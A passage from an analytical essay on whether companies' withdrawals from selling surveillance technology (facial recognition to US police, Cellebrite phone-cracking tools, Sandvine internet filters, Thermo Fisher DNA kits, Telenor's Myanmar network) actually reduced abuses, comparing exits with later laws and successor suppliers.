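By then, researchers and campaigners had been making the case against the technology for two years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and found it least accurate for darker-skinned women. The same year the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches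 were of people of colour, who made up a fifth of Congress. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that tests such software, reported that most algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

None of this had persuaded Amazon or Microsoft to stop. Looking back on the pledges in May 2021, ACLU campaigners Crockford and Takei recalled that both companies had rejected the organisation's demands to end sales to government. Amazon called a study of bias in its product misleading, and its shareholders voted down a proposal to limit sales. The public mood changed in June 2020. The research had given the companies a reason to stop, and the protests made it embarrassing to continue. IBM's example probably mattered less than the research or the protests, though it made the next announcement easier.

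### The suppliers that stayed

CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* reported that the specialist suppliers Clearview AI of New York, Ayonix of Japan, Cognitec of Germany and iOmniscient of Australia all said they would keep selling to police. NEC, the Japanese electronics group, posted a statement saying it was committed to its partnerships with law enforcement.

Much of the difference was financial. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CNN that the large American companies were innovators but "not very significant players" in this market, while for the specialists it was "their bread and butter". Ayonix alone had 60 to 70 police contracts worldwide.

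The specialists were also hard to shame. A researcher at Georgetown University's law school told *The Wall Street Journal* that most police contracts belonged to companies people had never heard of. Police often do not deal with the maker. NEC's algorithms, for example, reached many American forces through resellers such as DataWorks Plus of South Carolina. Clearview was better known because *The New York Times* had exposed it in January 2020 for collecting three billion photographs from the web. It faced lawsuits and angry letters from the platforms, but the publicity did not make it withdraw, since it had no other business to protect.

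The reason people gave for the withdrawals, that facial recognition misidentifies Black people, let rivals claim that a more accurate product would solve the problem. Ayonix's chief executive argued that the giants were admitting their own algorithms were weak, and Clearview said it had eliminated racial bias but offered no independent proof. NEC had a better case, since its software was among the most accurate that NIST tested. Krishna's objection to mass surveillance would have been harder to answer this way, because accurate software makes mass surveillance work better.

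Cognitec told CNN that it had stopped offering a tool for officers to identify suspects in the street, and that police should use matches only as leads. CNN found the tool still listed on the company's website. No evidence links the decision to the American pledges.

### What the police lost

The quantity withdrawn (q in the replacement formula) was tiny. Microsoft had no police customers to drop, and Rekognition's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. About a quarter of American state and local police departments had access to facial recognition by 2016, according to a Georgetown study, and Gartner counted more than 80 vendors worldwide by 2019. Police could still get the technology elsewhere, so the moratoriums probably did little to reduce the number of searches in 2020.

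A better argument for the moratoriums is that they prevented new sales. Amazon already ran computer systems for much of the American government, and records that the ACLU obtained in 2018 showed Washington County paying only a few dollars a month for Rekognition. At that price, thousands of small police forces could have added face matching as a routine extra, though nobody can say how many would have done so. Amazon's moratorium plausibly slowed adoption by forces that would not have sought out a specialist supplier, and that is the most anyone can reasonably claim for its direct effect.

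### How the promises held up

Amazon narrowed its promise within about two weeks. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the company's terms of service. The copy from 24 June 2020 does not mention the moratorium. By 26 June Amazon had added it, but only for police use of face comparison in criminal investigations. In May 2021 the company extended the moratorium until further notice, Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*.

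The moratorium is still in force in its narrow form. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, updated its terms in May 2026. They bar "police departments" from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. Another clause sets conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use it in such investigations. A trained person must check a match before anyone acts on it, the agency must tell the public how it uses the system, and sustained surveillance of one person requires an independent review such as a warrant. Together the two clauses suggest that some agencies other than police departments may use the feature for criminal work. AWS defines a law enforcement agency broadly enough to include the FBI.

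That gap became important in January 2024, when FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project based on Rekognition. The FBI planned to adapt the software to pick out nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and video. Neither Amazon nor the department would say whether this included matching faces. Amazon told Computer Weekly that its moratorium had only ever covered police departments and that nothing in the listing showed a breach. Amazon is probably right on the wording, but few readers of the June 2020 announcement would have guessed that "police" excluded the FBI.

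Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that a former Amazon employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition's facial recognition to British police during its moratorium, which Amazon denies. In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that the Home Office had given IBM a contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics platform. It would begin with fingerprints and later match faces for immigration officers and police. IBM did not dispute the contract, but said the system was not general-purpose and could not process video, so it was no use for mass surveillance. IBM had declined in 2020 to explain what it meant by "general purpose", which left room for a contract like this.

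Microsoft appears to have kept its promise, and in 2024 it also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Congress has not passed the law that Smith asked for, which was the condition for ending the ban.

### Growth without the giants

Clearview was growing before the moratoriums and grew quickly after 2020. It had more than 600 law enforcement users at the start of 2020 and 2,400 active accounts by June, some of them free trials. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images* reported 3,100 law enforcement clients by 2022. The company put the number of police searches at one million in March 2023 and two million about a year later, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*.

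A Clearview search is also more intrusive than a Rekognition search. Police who used Rekognition compared a face with pictures they had loaded themselves, typically mugshots. Clearview's users compare it with 50 billion images from the web, most of them of people the police never arrested. Any force that chose Clearview because Amazon was unavailable therefore ended up with a more harmful tool. The number of forces that did so is unknown, and Clearview's growth before June 2020 suggests that it could find customers without Amazon's withdrawal.

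Clearview was still a small company in early 2025, with $16 million in annual recurring revenue and no profit. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs* described four years of weak sales to federal agencies. Amazon took in $16 million about every 15 minutes in 2024. Clearview, unlike the big companies, could not afford to leave a market of this size.

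Federal demand then rose under the Trump administration. BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security* reported a deal with ICE worth about $10 million in 2025 and a one-year, $225,000 contract with Customs and Border Protection (CBP) in February 2026. That summer the State Department moved to buy licences for the Colombian police. In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had used the software for months before publishing a notice to buy six accounts for missing-person cases.

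The largest expansion uses software from NEC. Immigration agents carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which photographs a face and searches government records for the person's name and date of birth. According to DHS's inventory of AI systems, NEC supplies the technology to CBP, and ICE has had access through CBP since May 2025. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that the searches draw on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images.

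ICE relies on facial recognition matches more heavily than police usually do. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (November 2025) objected that ICE treated a match as definitive. The civil liberties groups behind the letter knew of no other American law enforcement agency with such a policy, and cited a report that ICE had wrongly judged a US citizen deportable based on a match. ICE now wants local police to have the app too, and Cox's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) reported that more than a thousand agencies might get it.

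If Amazon had stayed in the market and won the immigration contract it was seeking, agents might have had such an app sooner. They had one by 2025 anyway, and neither Amazon's promise nor Microsoft's clearly prevented the company from supplying it.

### Axon changes its mind

Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, rejected facial recognition in 2019, a year before the tech giants did. Its ethics board had advised that the technology was too unreliable and biased for body cameras. According to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), chief executive Rick Smith said that "current face matching technology" raised serious ethical concerns, and he also cited technical limits. An objection to current technology no longer applies once the company decides that the technology has improved. The board also lost much of its authority in 2022, when most of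 its members resigned over Axon's plan for drones armed with Tasers.

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that recognise faces, with up to 50 officers taking part. The cameras checked faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people, but officers received no alerts in the street and reviewed the matches later. Police and Axon said they would delete images that matched nobody. A former chair of Axon's ethics board told AP he was concerned, and Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had begun without the necessary approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

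The trial was limited to one city and did not amount to a general return to the market. When Axon (2026) announced its next camera that October, it did not mention facial recognition, although it advertised 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and room for future features. Still, Axon had done the most to establish the norm that body cameras should not recognise faces, and it kept to that norm for only about six years. The big firms' moratoriums did not preserve it.

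### The law the firms asked for

Amazon and Microsoft both presented their moves as a way to leave time for a national law. The Justice in Policing Act, which Krishna praised in his letter, limited federal use of facial recognition and banned its use with police body cameras. The bill came before the pledges, so they cannot have inspired those limits. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2020 and again in March 2021, but the Senate never did. Later in June 2020, Democrats introduced a stricter bill that would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and made it much harder for state and local police to do so, but it also failed.

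Campaigners doubted that the companies wanted strict rules. Crockford and Takei accused Microsoft of lobbying for rules that civil rights groups opposed. In spring 2020, Washington State adopted a law whose sponsor worked for Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules*. California blocked a bill that the company supported. Amazon had lobbied against regulation of facial recognition. Both firms could sincerely want a law that still let them sell the technology under conditions, the kind Microsoft had been proposing since 2018.

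States and cities did legislate, and several of them had started before the companies moved.

| Date of adoption | Place | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco | Ban on use by city agencies, including police |
| October 2019 | California | Ban in police body cameras, from 2020 to 2022 |
| January 2020 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Ban on use by the city |
| March 2020 | Washington State | Conditions on government use, from July 2021 |
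| June 2020 | Boston | Ban on use by the city |
| September 2020 | Portland, Oregon | Ban on use by the city, and by private businesses in public places |
| December 2020 | Massachusetts | Court order required for most police searches |
| Spring 2021 | Virginia | Ban for local police unless the legislature approves |
| June 2021 | King County, Washington | Ban on use by the county |
| Summer 2021 | Maine | Ban on most government use |

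By May 2021 Crockford and Takei counted nearly 20 city bans. The first came a year before IBM's letter, and Boston was close to passing its ban when the companies made their announcements. Portland's council had been discussing a ban since 2019, and Amazon was among those lobbying it. On the day Boston's council voted, *The New York Times* reported the first known wrongful arrest resulting from a false face match. Detroit police had held Robert Williams, a Black man, after a search on a system that used an NEC algorithm. The protests and earlier studies gave legislators enough reason to act.

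The pledges may have helped supporters of bans make their case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged lawmakers that June to treat the companies' retreat as an admission of harm and to use the pause to pass bans. A councillor could fairly say that even Amazon would not sell the software to police. This might have sped up a vote or two, but it would not explain a movement that had begun in San Francisco in 2019.

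City bans limit police more than the moratoriums did, because they apply whoever the supplier is. Police in Boston cannot legally switch from Amazon to Clearview. But governments can undo bans. Virginia replaced its ban with conditions in 2022, New Orleans relaxed its own the same year, and California let its body-camera ban lapse at the start of 2023. Some officers in San Francisco and Austin also avoided their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them, *The Washington Post* reported in 2024. Cities cannot bind federal agents, who may use Mobile Fortify in San Francisco or Boston as freely as anywhere else.

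## What kept running after the seller left: surveillance exports

A company that withdraws can stop supplying a technology but, unlike a city that bans it, cannot forbid its use. Amazon could block police from using part of Rekognition because the software ran on Amazon's computers. But wiretapping systems, phone-cracking kits, internet filters and DNA analysers are usually kept on the customer's premises, and many keep working after the maker withdraws.

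### What a seller can cut off

When a seller leaves, it stops supplying new equipment, but its customers keep what they have already bought. For existing customers, q in the replacement formula is therefore close to zero on the day of the exit. It grows as machines break down, licences expire and people switch to phones and apps that the old tools cannot read. How fast it grows depends on what else the seller can withdraw.

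| What the seller stops | What the customer loses | How use can continue |
|---|---|---|
| New sales | Additional units | Resellers and second-hand dealers supply them |
| Updates | Access to newer phones, apps and networks | Old software still works on old targets |
| Licence renewals | The software, once the licence runs out | Some licences do not expire |
| Repairs and training | Help when something breaks | Local contractors take over |
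| Remote access | The whole system, if the seller can disable it | The customer keeps it offline, or the maker never built a switch |

Remote access is the strongest of these tools, but older products often lacked it. Nikhil Gyamlani, a former consultant who had developed monitoring systems and sold them to governments in the Middle East, said in *Torture in Bahrain Becomes Routine With Help From Nokia Siemens* (Silver and Elgin, 2011) that nobody could shut the equipment down remotely once it was installed. He was starting a company whose products would have remote kill switches, though governments buying surveillance equipment have an obvious reason to prefer products without them.

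### Iran's monitoring centre

In the second half of 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture of the Finnish company Nokia and the German company Siemens, supplied Iran's national telephone company with a monitoring centre for listening in on subscribers' calls. An American press report revealed the sale the following April (excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fed contractor, cell phone maker sold spy system to Iran*). It became a scandal in June, when the authorities put down mass protests over the presidential election. That month the company said in *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran* (2009) that the centre could monitor only local voice calls. According to Access Now, the company conceded in a further statement that the centre could also intercept text messages.

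By then the company no longer owned the unit that made monitoring centres. It had completed the sale to Perusa, a private investment fund, on 31 March 2009. In June 2009 it explained that the unit's customers were outside its core business. Two years later a spokesman told Silver and Elgin that the risk of human rights abuse had been a major reason for the sale. The first explanation is easier to believe, because it was given when a principled reason would have helped the company.

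A better candidate for a principled withdrawal is Nokia Siemens Networks' decision, also in 2009, to halt all work on monitoring centres in Iran. In its *Statement to the [European Parliament] Public Hearing on New Information Technologies*, the company admitted that it should have understood the situation in Iran better in advance. It later promised not to supply monitoring centres to any country. EUobserver's *EU company admits blame for sale of phone-snooping gadgets to Iran* noted that the company still sold "passive" interception functions, which need instructions about whom to intercept.

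None of this removed the centre from Iran, and the state soon had a stronger system. Reuters' *Chinese firm helps Iran spy on citizens* reported in March 2012 that the Chinese manufacturer ZTE had signed a €98.6 million contract with the same telephone company in December 2010. The deal included a system that could monitor landline, mobile and internet traffic, read emails and chats, and locate users. In the formula, h' was well above h. But ZTE had presented its interception products to an Iranian government research centre in May 2008, before Nokia Siemens delivered its own, so Iran might have bought them anyway.

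ZTE then said it was no longer seeking new business in Iran, as The Register's *ZTE winds down Iran biz after espionage claims* (2012) reported. Its Chinese rival Huawei had said much the same the previous December. Publicity therefore influenced Chinese suppliers too, but only after the equipment had arrived. Citizen Lab's *You Move, They Follow* (2023) examines leaked plans for a later system that connects Iran's regulator directly to mobile operators' customer records. The system would let officials list the phones near a given mast or force a phone onto a slower network. Russian, British and Canadian firms had held advanced talks about supplying services, but the researchers saw no signed final contracts.

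The unit Nokia Siemens sold kept operating under a new name, Trovicor, with most of its roughly 170 staff. It took over the maintenance contracts for Siemens surveillance equipment, according to Reporter ohne Grenzen, the German branch of Reporters Without Borders. One customer was Bahrain. Abdul Ghani Al Khanjar, a human rights activist there, told Silver and Elgin that interrogators who had him beaten in 2010 confronted him with transcripts of his text messages. He had sent one of the messages in June 2009, after the sale. When asked about the region, Nokia Siemens said it had kept few records of the business.

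According to IFEX, a free-expression network, the German office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinationals later decided that the evidence did not show that Trovicor was present in Bahrain in 2011. The sale had made it harder for outsiders to establish who was responsible.

### Cellebrite in China, Russia and Serbia

The Israeli company Cellebrite sells tools that police connect to seized phones to get past the lock and copy the contents. It has announced exits from six places, including China, Russia and Serbia, after journalists, lawyers or researchers exposed abuses. These exits are the best evidence of how long a tool can stay in use after its seller leaves.

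Joshua Wong, a leader of Hong Kong's democracy movement, said that police had used Cellebrite's technology on his phone during the 2019 protests, and the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* then reported on the company's business with repressive governments. On 7 October 2020 Cellebrite (2020) announced that it would immediately stop selling to Hong Kong and China. One week later, a procurement notice recorded that police in Guangxi province had bought its software, according to The Intercept's *Chinese Police Kept Buying Cellebrite Phone Crackers* (2021). In November a reseller showed border guards in Tibet how to extract chats from the messaging app WeChat. In May 2021 another reseller advised customers to keep their devices offline so that they would not become unusable, and promised offline updates.

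Cellebrite (2021) replied that it had deactivated all units in both markets and had no record of later sales. It also said that the Beijing reseller had attested to destroying its stock, and that the firm that supplied the border guards had never been an authorised dealer. The company may well have ended its own sales, but its reply does not address devices that their owners kept offline, a practice the Beijing reseller had recommended.

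Chinese police had good reason to go to this trouble. Daniel Sprick, an expert on Chinese policing at the University of Cologne, told The Intercept that Chinese writing on the subject treated Cellebrite as a benchmark that local producers had not come close to matching. Bloomberg reported that Cellebrite's Swedish rival MSAB also left Hong Kong and China in 2020. Withdrawals should have the most effect when expertise is this scarce and two leading suppliers leave, and these may have left police with ageing tools. Nobody has measured whether police searched fewer phones as a result.

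On 18 March 2021, after a lawsuit by the Israeli human rights lawyer Eitay Mack, Cellebrite (2021) announced that it would stop selling to Russia and Belarus. On 31 May, Russian security officers took the opposition activist Andrey Pivovarov off a plane in St Petersburg and confiscated his devices. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* found traces on his iPhone of a connection to a Cellebrite device on 17 June, three months after the announcement. An Interior Ministry report from his prosecution names the Cellebrite products the examiners used and shows that they searched the phone for the names of other opposition figures. A court sentenced him to four years in prison, and he left Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

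In October 2022, Yaron's *Russia still using Israeli tech to hack detainees' cellphones, investigation reveals* used documents from Russia's Investigative Committee to show that the committee was still using Cellebrite's tools. Cellebrite (2022) called the allegations false and said that any such users had no licence. In 2026 its marketing chief wrote to the Citizen Lab that the equipment left in Russia no longer worked on modern devices (Gee, *Response Requested*, 2026).

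Gee is probably right that an abandoned tool becomes less able to open new phones. But Pivovarov's iPhone 12 was a model from late 2020, and the tool's software was only months out of date in June 2021. A phone in police custody receives no updates either, so the old tool can still open it later. Citizen Lab blames the product's design, which let the devices work offline and kept many functions running without updates.

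In Serbia, the company's announcement is harder to reconcile with its customers' behaviour. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2024) described how the authorities unlocked the phones of journalists and activists with Cellebrite's tools and used a home-grown spyware program called NoviSpy. In February 2025 Cellebrite stopped the use of its products by "the relevant customers", a phrase quoted in Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) that does not identify them. In April the Interior Ministry bought more than 30 Cellebrite licences, valid until mid-2026, from a Belgrade dealer, according to SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*, which cites Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

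The suspension may have covered only some police units, or the dealer's four-year contract may have continued despite it. Whatever the explanation, this is more damaging to Cellebrite than the Russian case. Old software in Russia could run without its maker's help, but a company that controls its licences ought to be able to stop their renewal.

Researchers had less success with Jordan and Kenya. Citizen Lab reported in early 2026 that police in both countries had used Cellebrite's tools on activists. The company would not commit to an investigation, and a spokesman said that "high confidence is not direct evidence", according to Franceschi-Bicchierai, in *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools* (2026). Cellebrite is now moving its customers to subscriptions, under which it says devices will stop working as soon as the licence expires. If it completes the change,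 a future exit could end use of its tools within about a year.

### Sandvine, from Belarus to 56 countries

Sandvine, a Canadian company then owned by the American investment firm Francisco Partners, made equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic and can slow, block or alter it. Belarus cut off much of its internet after the disputed presidential election of August 2020, and Bloomberg reported that the state had used Sandvine's equipment, bought through a Russian contractor. Executives at first defended the deal to staff. In September the company cancelled the deal, saying that someone had breached the licence by inserting custom code to obstruct the flow of information.

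Sandvine's equipment was already in Minsk when the company withdrew. Belarus continued to restrict mobile internet during the protests of autumn 2020 and blocked its most popular news site, Tut.by, in May 2021. Public evidence does not show whether Sandvine's equipment was used for any of this. A state can also order its telephone companies to block sites.

Sandvine stayed in Egypt, where the Citizen Lab had identified its equipment in 2018. In September 2023 the lab concluded that someone had used a Sandvine device on an Egyptian network to direct the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who planned to run for president, to the spyware Predator. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive American goods without a licence. That September Sandvine promised to leave 56 countries that it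 judged undemocratic. It had already left 32 of them and planned to leave Egypt by the end of March 2025. The department took Sandvine off the list in October 2024, and the company has since renamed itself AppLogic Networks.

After Sandvine left Pakistan, the Chinese company Geedge Networks, which sells internet filtering systems abroad, took over as supplier of the national filter. It ran its own software on some of the hardware Sandvine had left behind, which made changing supplier cheaper for the government than starting again. Amnesty International and the research group InterSecLab described the takeover in September 2025, in studies of a large leak from Geedge.

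### Thermo Fisher in Xinjiang and Tibet

Human Rights Watch reported in December 2017 that officials in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a mass scale, were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65. The organization named the American company Thermo Fisher Scientific as a supplier of DNA sequencers to the region's police. In February 2019, in the same week that *The New York Times* published its own investigation, the company said it would stop selling and servicing its human identification products in Xinjiang.

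Thermo Fisher stopped selling DNA identification equipment in Xinjiang in 2019 but kept selling it in the rest of China. In June 2021 *The New York Times* found from contracts that Xinjiang's police were still getting the company's equipment through Chinese dealers. When a company stops selling to only one region of a country, a dealer in another province can still buy its goods legally and send them on.

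In September 2022 the Citizen Lab estimated that police in Tibet had taken between about 920,000 and 1.2 million DNA samples since 2016, equivalent to a quarter to a third of the population. The Intercept reported that police there had also bought Thermo Fisher's supplies. When the company confirmed at the start of 2024 that it had ended sales of these products in Tibet, the mass collection had been under way for more than seven years. Unlike a phone-cracking tool, which goes out of date, a DNA profile identifies a person and helps to identify relatives for life. Chinese manufacturers also make testing kits, so police can add new samples to the database without Thermo Fisher.

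### Which came first, the exit or the law

The main international control on this trade dates from December 2013. That month the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, some forty countries that coordinate their controls on arms and on civilian goods with military or security uses, added systems that operate spyware and equipment for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic to their common list. Britain and France proposed the additions after the Arab uprisings of 2011 exposed what British and French companies were selling to governments in the region.

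Nokia Siemens had stopped its work in Iran four years earlier, but politicians cited the sale and paid little attention to the withdrawal. Days after the protests began, US Senators Schumer and Graham proposed barring firms that sold such technology to Iran from federal contracts, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Senators Want To Punish Nokia, Siemens Over Iran* (2009). Congress passed a law to that effect in 2010. A year later, government auditors could not identify any company supplying the technology, partly because the trade was secretive.

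In February 2010 the European Parliament criticised Nokia Siemens by name, as Fildes reported in *MEPs condemn Nokia Siemens 'surveillance tech' in Iran* (2010). That June, a European Commission official still rejected legal restrictions on exporters. The EU changed its position only after the uprisings. Privacy International's *European Council bans export of surveillance technologies to Iranian authorities* reports that the member states adopted the ban in March 2012.

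| Withdrawal | Nearest legal control | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia Siemens stops monitoring-centre work in Iran, 2009 | EU ban on such exports to Iran, March 2012 | Exit |
| Thermo Fisher leaves Xinjiang, February 2019 | Xinjiang's police join the US Entity List, October 2019 | Exit |
| Cellebrite leaves China and Hong Kong, 7 October 2020 | US controls on phone forensics tools, 5 October 2020 | Law |
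| Cellebrite leaves Russia, March 2021 | Broad Western export bans, from February 2022 | Exit |
| Sandvine promises to leave 56 countries, September 2024 | Sandvine joins the US Entity List, February 2024 | Law |

The early exits do not seem to have led to the laws that followed. American lawmakers raised Thermo Fisher's sales with the Commerce Department in 2018, before the company acted. The 2022 export bans were a response to the invasion of Ukraine.

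In the other two cases, the law clearly helped cause the exit. Cellebrite attributed its departure from China to "a change in U.S. regulations". It did not name the rule, but controls on phone forensics tools, which implemented a 2019 Wassenaar decision, had appeared two days earlier. Sandvine promised far more than it had after Belarus, when it faced only bad publicity. It could lawfully have kept selling to most of those 56 countries, but doing so without American components would have been difficult, so the pledge is at best a borderline case of principled withdrawal.

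Export controls have weaknesses of their own. China and Israel are outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, although Israel copies the arrangement's lists into national law. Members decide for themselves which exports to license. The United States did not issue its rule on spyware tools until October 2021, because security researchers objected that an earlier draft would have stopped them from sharing information about software flaws.

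The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation went further than the common list. If an exporter's own checks show that an unlisted surveillance product may be used for repression, the exporter must tell its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Control of these exports still depends on that authority's judgement. The *Letter on French exports of cyber surveillance tools to the Egyptian regime* (2021), addressed to the Commission's president, complained that France's licensing office had authorised sales to Egypt by three companies. Those sales began under the older rules, but the same office applies the 2021 regulation.

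### Whether the spyware market shrank or moved

Governments have tried harder to restrict spyware, which infects phones remotely, than any other part of the surveillance trade. The United States put the Israeli firm NSO Group, maker of the Pegasus spyware, on the Entity List in November 2021, and sanctioned people and companies behind Predator in March 2024. Both products survived these measures. NSO struggled with debt and lost business, and in October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought control of it. In June 2025 the security company Recorded Future found new Predator infrastructure and signs of a customer in Mozambique.

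The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted 561 companies, investors and other participants in 46 countries in its September 2025 survey of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, up from 435 in the previous edition. Some of the increase comes from a more thorough search, and the total includes firms that have closed, so it does not prove that sales grew. The change in ownership is clearer, with 31 American investors identified, 20 of them new. The United States, which has the toughest controls, is therefore an important source of the industry's money.

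Spyware sellers have more control over their customers than Nokia Siemens had. Spyware needs a steady supply of undiscovered flaws, because phone makers repair the old ones, and it soon stops working for a customer who loses that supply. Leaked material that Amnesty International published in December 2025 suggested that staff at Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, could connect remotely to customers' systems. A company with that access would find it hard to claim that it could not know about abuses or stop them.

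The Israeli spyware company Paragon ended its contracts with Italy in February 2025, after WhatsApp revealed that Paragon's customers had targeted about 90 WhatsApp users, including an Italian journalist. By then an American investment firm had agreed to buy Paragon, and in August 2025 the US government lifted a hold on Paragon's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

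## Who got the network: telecom operators leaving authoritarian states

A telecom operator that leaves an authoritarian state hands over a working network, the staff who run it, and records of whom millions of customers called and where they were at the time. This is far more than Nokia Siemens Networks left in Iran, which was a monitoring centre, or Cellebrite left in China, which was phone-cracking kits. The host government usually has a say in who takes over the network, staff and records.

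### Why an operator cannot simply switch off

A mobile operator's licence from the host government commonly requires it to maintain the service, store certain records and seek approval before selling. The operator cannot take its masts and data centres out of the country. Most of its staff are local and will remain after the foreign managers leave, so the government can punish them for what head office does.

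An operator's most sensitive data are its call records, which list the numbers involved in each call, its time and length, and the mast that carried it. They don't include what anyone said, but police can use them to work out a person's contacts and movements. Telenor needs them to bill customers and run the service. Its spokeswoman told AFP that Myanmar required operators to keep them "for several years", according to Frontier Myanmar.

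### Telenor in Myanmar before the coup

Myanmar's army gave up direct rule in 2011. Telenor, which is 54% owned by the Norwegian state, opened there in September 2014 with the Norwegian government's encouragement. It grew to 18 million subscribers and made good profits.

The authorities' demands grew over the same period. According to the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025), they asked for customers' past call records nine times in 2014 and 97 times in 2020, and Telenor met 94% of the 2020 requests. (The contact point hears complaints against Norwegian companies under the OECD's guidelines for multinationals.) Officials also ordered Telenor to shut down the internet in parts of Rakhine and Chin states, block independent news sites and install equipment for listening to live calls. Telenor bought, installed and tested the interception equipment, even though EU sanctions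 had covered such technology since 2018. It did not activate the equipment.

The consultancy Article One warned Telenor in January 2021 that the demands were becoming more severe. Telenor had no plan for leaving Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February.

### From the coup to the sale

For two weeks Telenor published each order it received. It stopped on 14 February, fearing for its employees' safety. In mid-March the authorities cut off mobile internet across the country. Telenor protested to the regulator but could not reverse the order.

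On 8 July 2021 Telenor announced that it would sell its whole Myanmar subsidiary for $105 million to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company co-founded by the former prime minister Najib Mikati. M1 would pay $55 million of that over five years. Telenor had written off its investment in May, according to ForUM's *Telenor’s disengagement in Myanmar facing OECD Guidelines complaint*. By July, its accounts therefore showed little financial reason to stay.

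Telenor did not explain its main reason for leaving until September. The authorities expected it to switch on the interception equipment, which Telenor said would breach its own standards and the sanctions. IHRB noted that Telenor could have sought an exemption from the sanctions.

By November it was clear that the army would approve the sale only if a local company took the majority. M1 found a partner in Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar conglomerate with close ties to the military. The government barred Telenor's senior managers from leaving the country without permission. The sale went through on 25 March 2022, almost fourteen months after the coup, and the business now trades as ATOM.

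Telenor had defended the sale by saying it would preserve a fourth operator independent of the regime. The contact point concluded that this argument no longer held once Shwe Byain Phyu was the majority owner. Telenor checked the new partner's integrity but never spoke to it. Its contract with M1 did not require any human rights policies, although M1 had said orally that it aimed to continue Telenor's work in that area.

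### What happened to the users

Telenor refused to activate interception, but after the coup it met every request for call records. It reported meeting 96% of the 153 requests it received in 2021, so the six or so refusals must all date from January, before the coup. One request could cover several people, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK put the number of customers affected at about 1,300, nearly 500 of whom risked arrest if the army got their data.

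One of the customers was Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former member of parliament who had joined the resistance. Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026) report in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* that the army arrested him a few weeks after Telenor passed on his records, and later hanged him. The dates suggest a connection but do not prove one. The contact point did not examine individual cases. It thought Telenor's data had probably been "part of a puzzle", since the authorities could also draw on banks, apps and other operators.

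All of this happened while Telenor still owned the network. The sale then gave the new owners the stored records and the interception equipment. In 2024, an independent study that Telenor funded advised people in Myanmar to assume that all four mobile operators were probably intercepting calls and messages in real time. ATOM publishes nothing about the orders it receives.

The country's internet also became less free. Zhang, in *When telecom giants leave, what happens to their users?*, counts 85 shutdowns in 2024 and 95 in 2025, and cites a local organisation's figure of at least 1,840 arrests for online expression between February 2022 and October 2024. The sale is not to blame for most of this, because the army gave the same orders to every operator.

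The replacement rate in the formula was about 1, since the same network went on serving the same people. The successor was worse than Telenor had been in 2020, but the fair comparison is with Telenor as it would have been had it stayed. In *Many voices wanted Telenor to remain in Myanmar*, the company's chair, Wærsted, admitted that it would have switched on the interception equipment if the army had threatened its employees, so staying might only have delayed live interception. Users certainly lost an owner that objected, delayed and, while it could, published the orders it received.

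### Telenor's case and its critics'

Telenor considered leaving by returning its licence, switching off the network or selling. Its critics wanted it to stay, or to destroy the records before it left. All of these options had serious drawbacks.

| Course | Likely result for customers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Service continues, and requests for records continue too | Pressure to activate interception in breach of sanctions |
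| Return the licence | Depends on who takes over | Telenor said it would still have to preserve the records |
| Switch off | Millions lose their connection, as do hospitals and banks | Reprisals against staff |
| Delete the records | Less for the army to search, if the deletion works | Staff face charges under martial law |
| Sell | Service continues under a new owner | The owner gets the records and the equipment |

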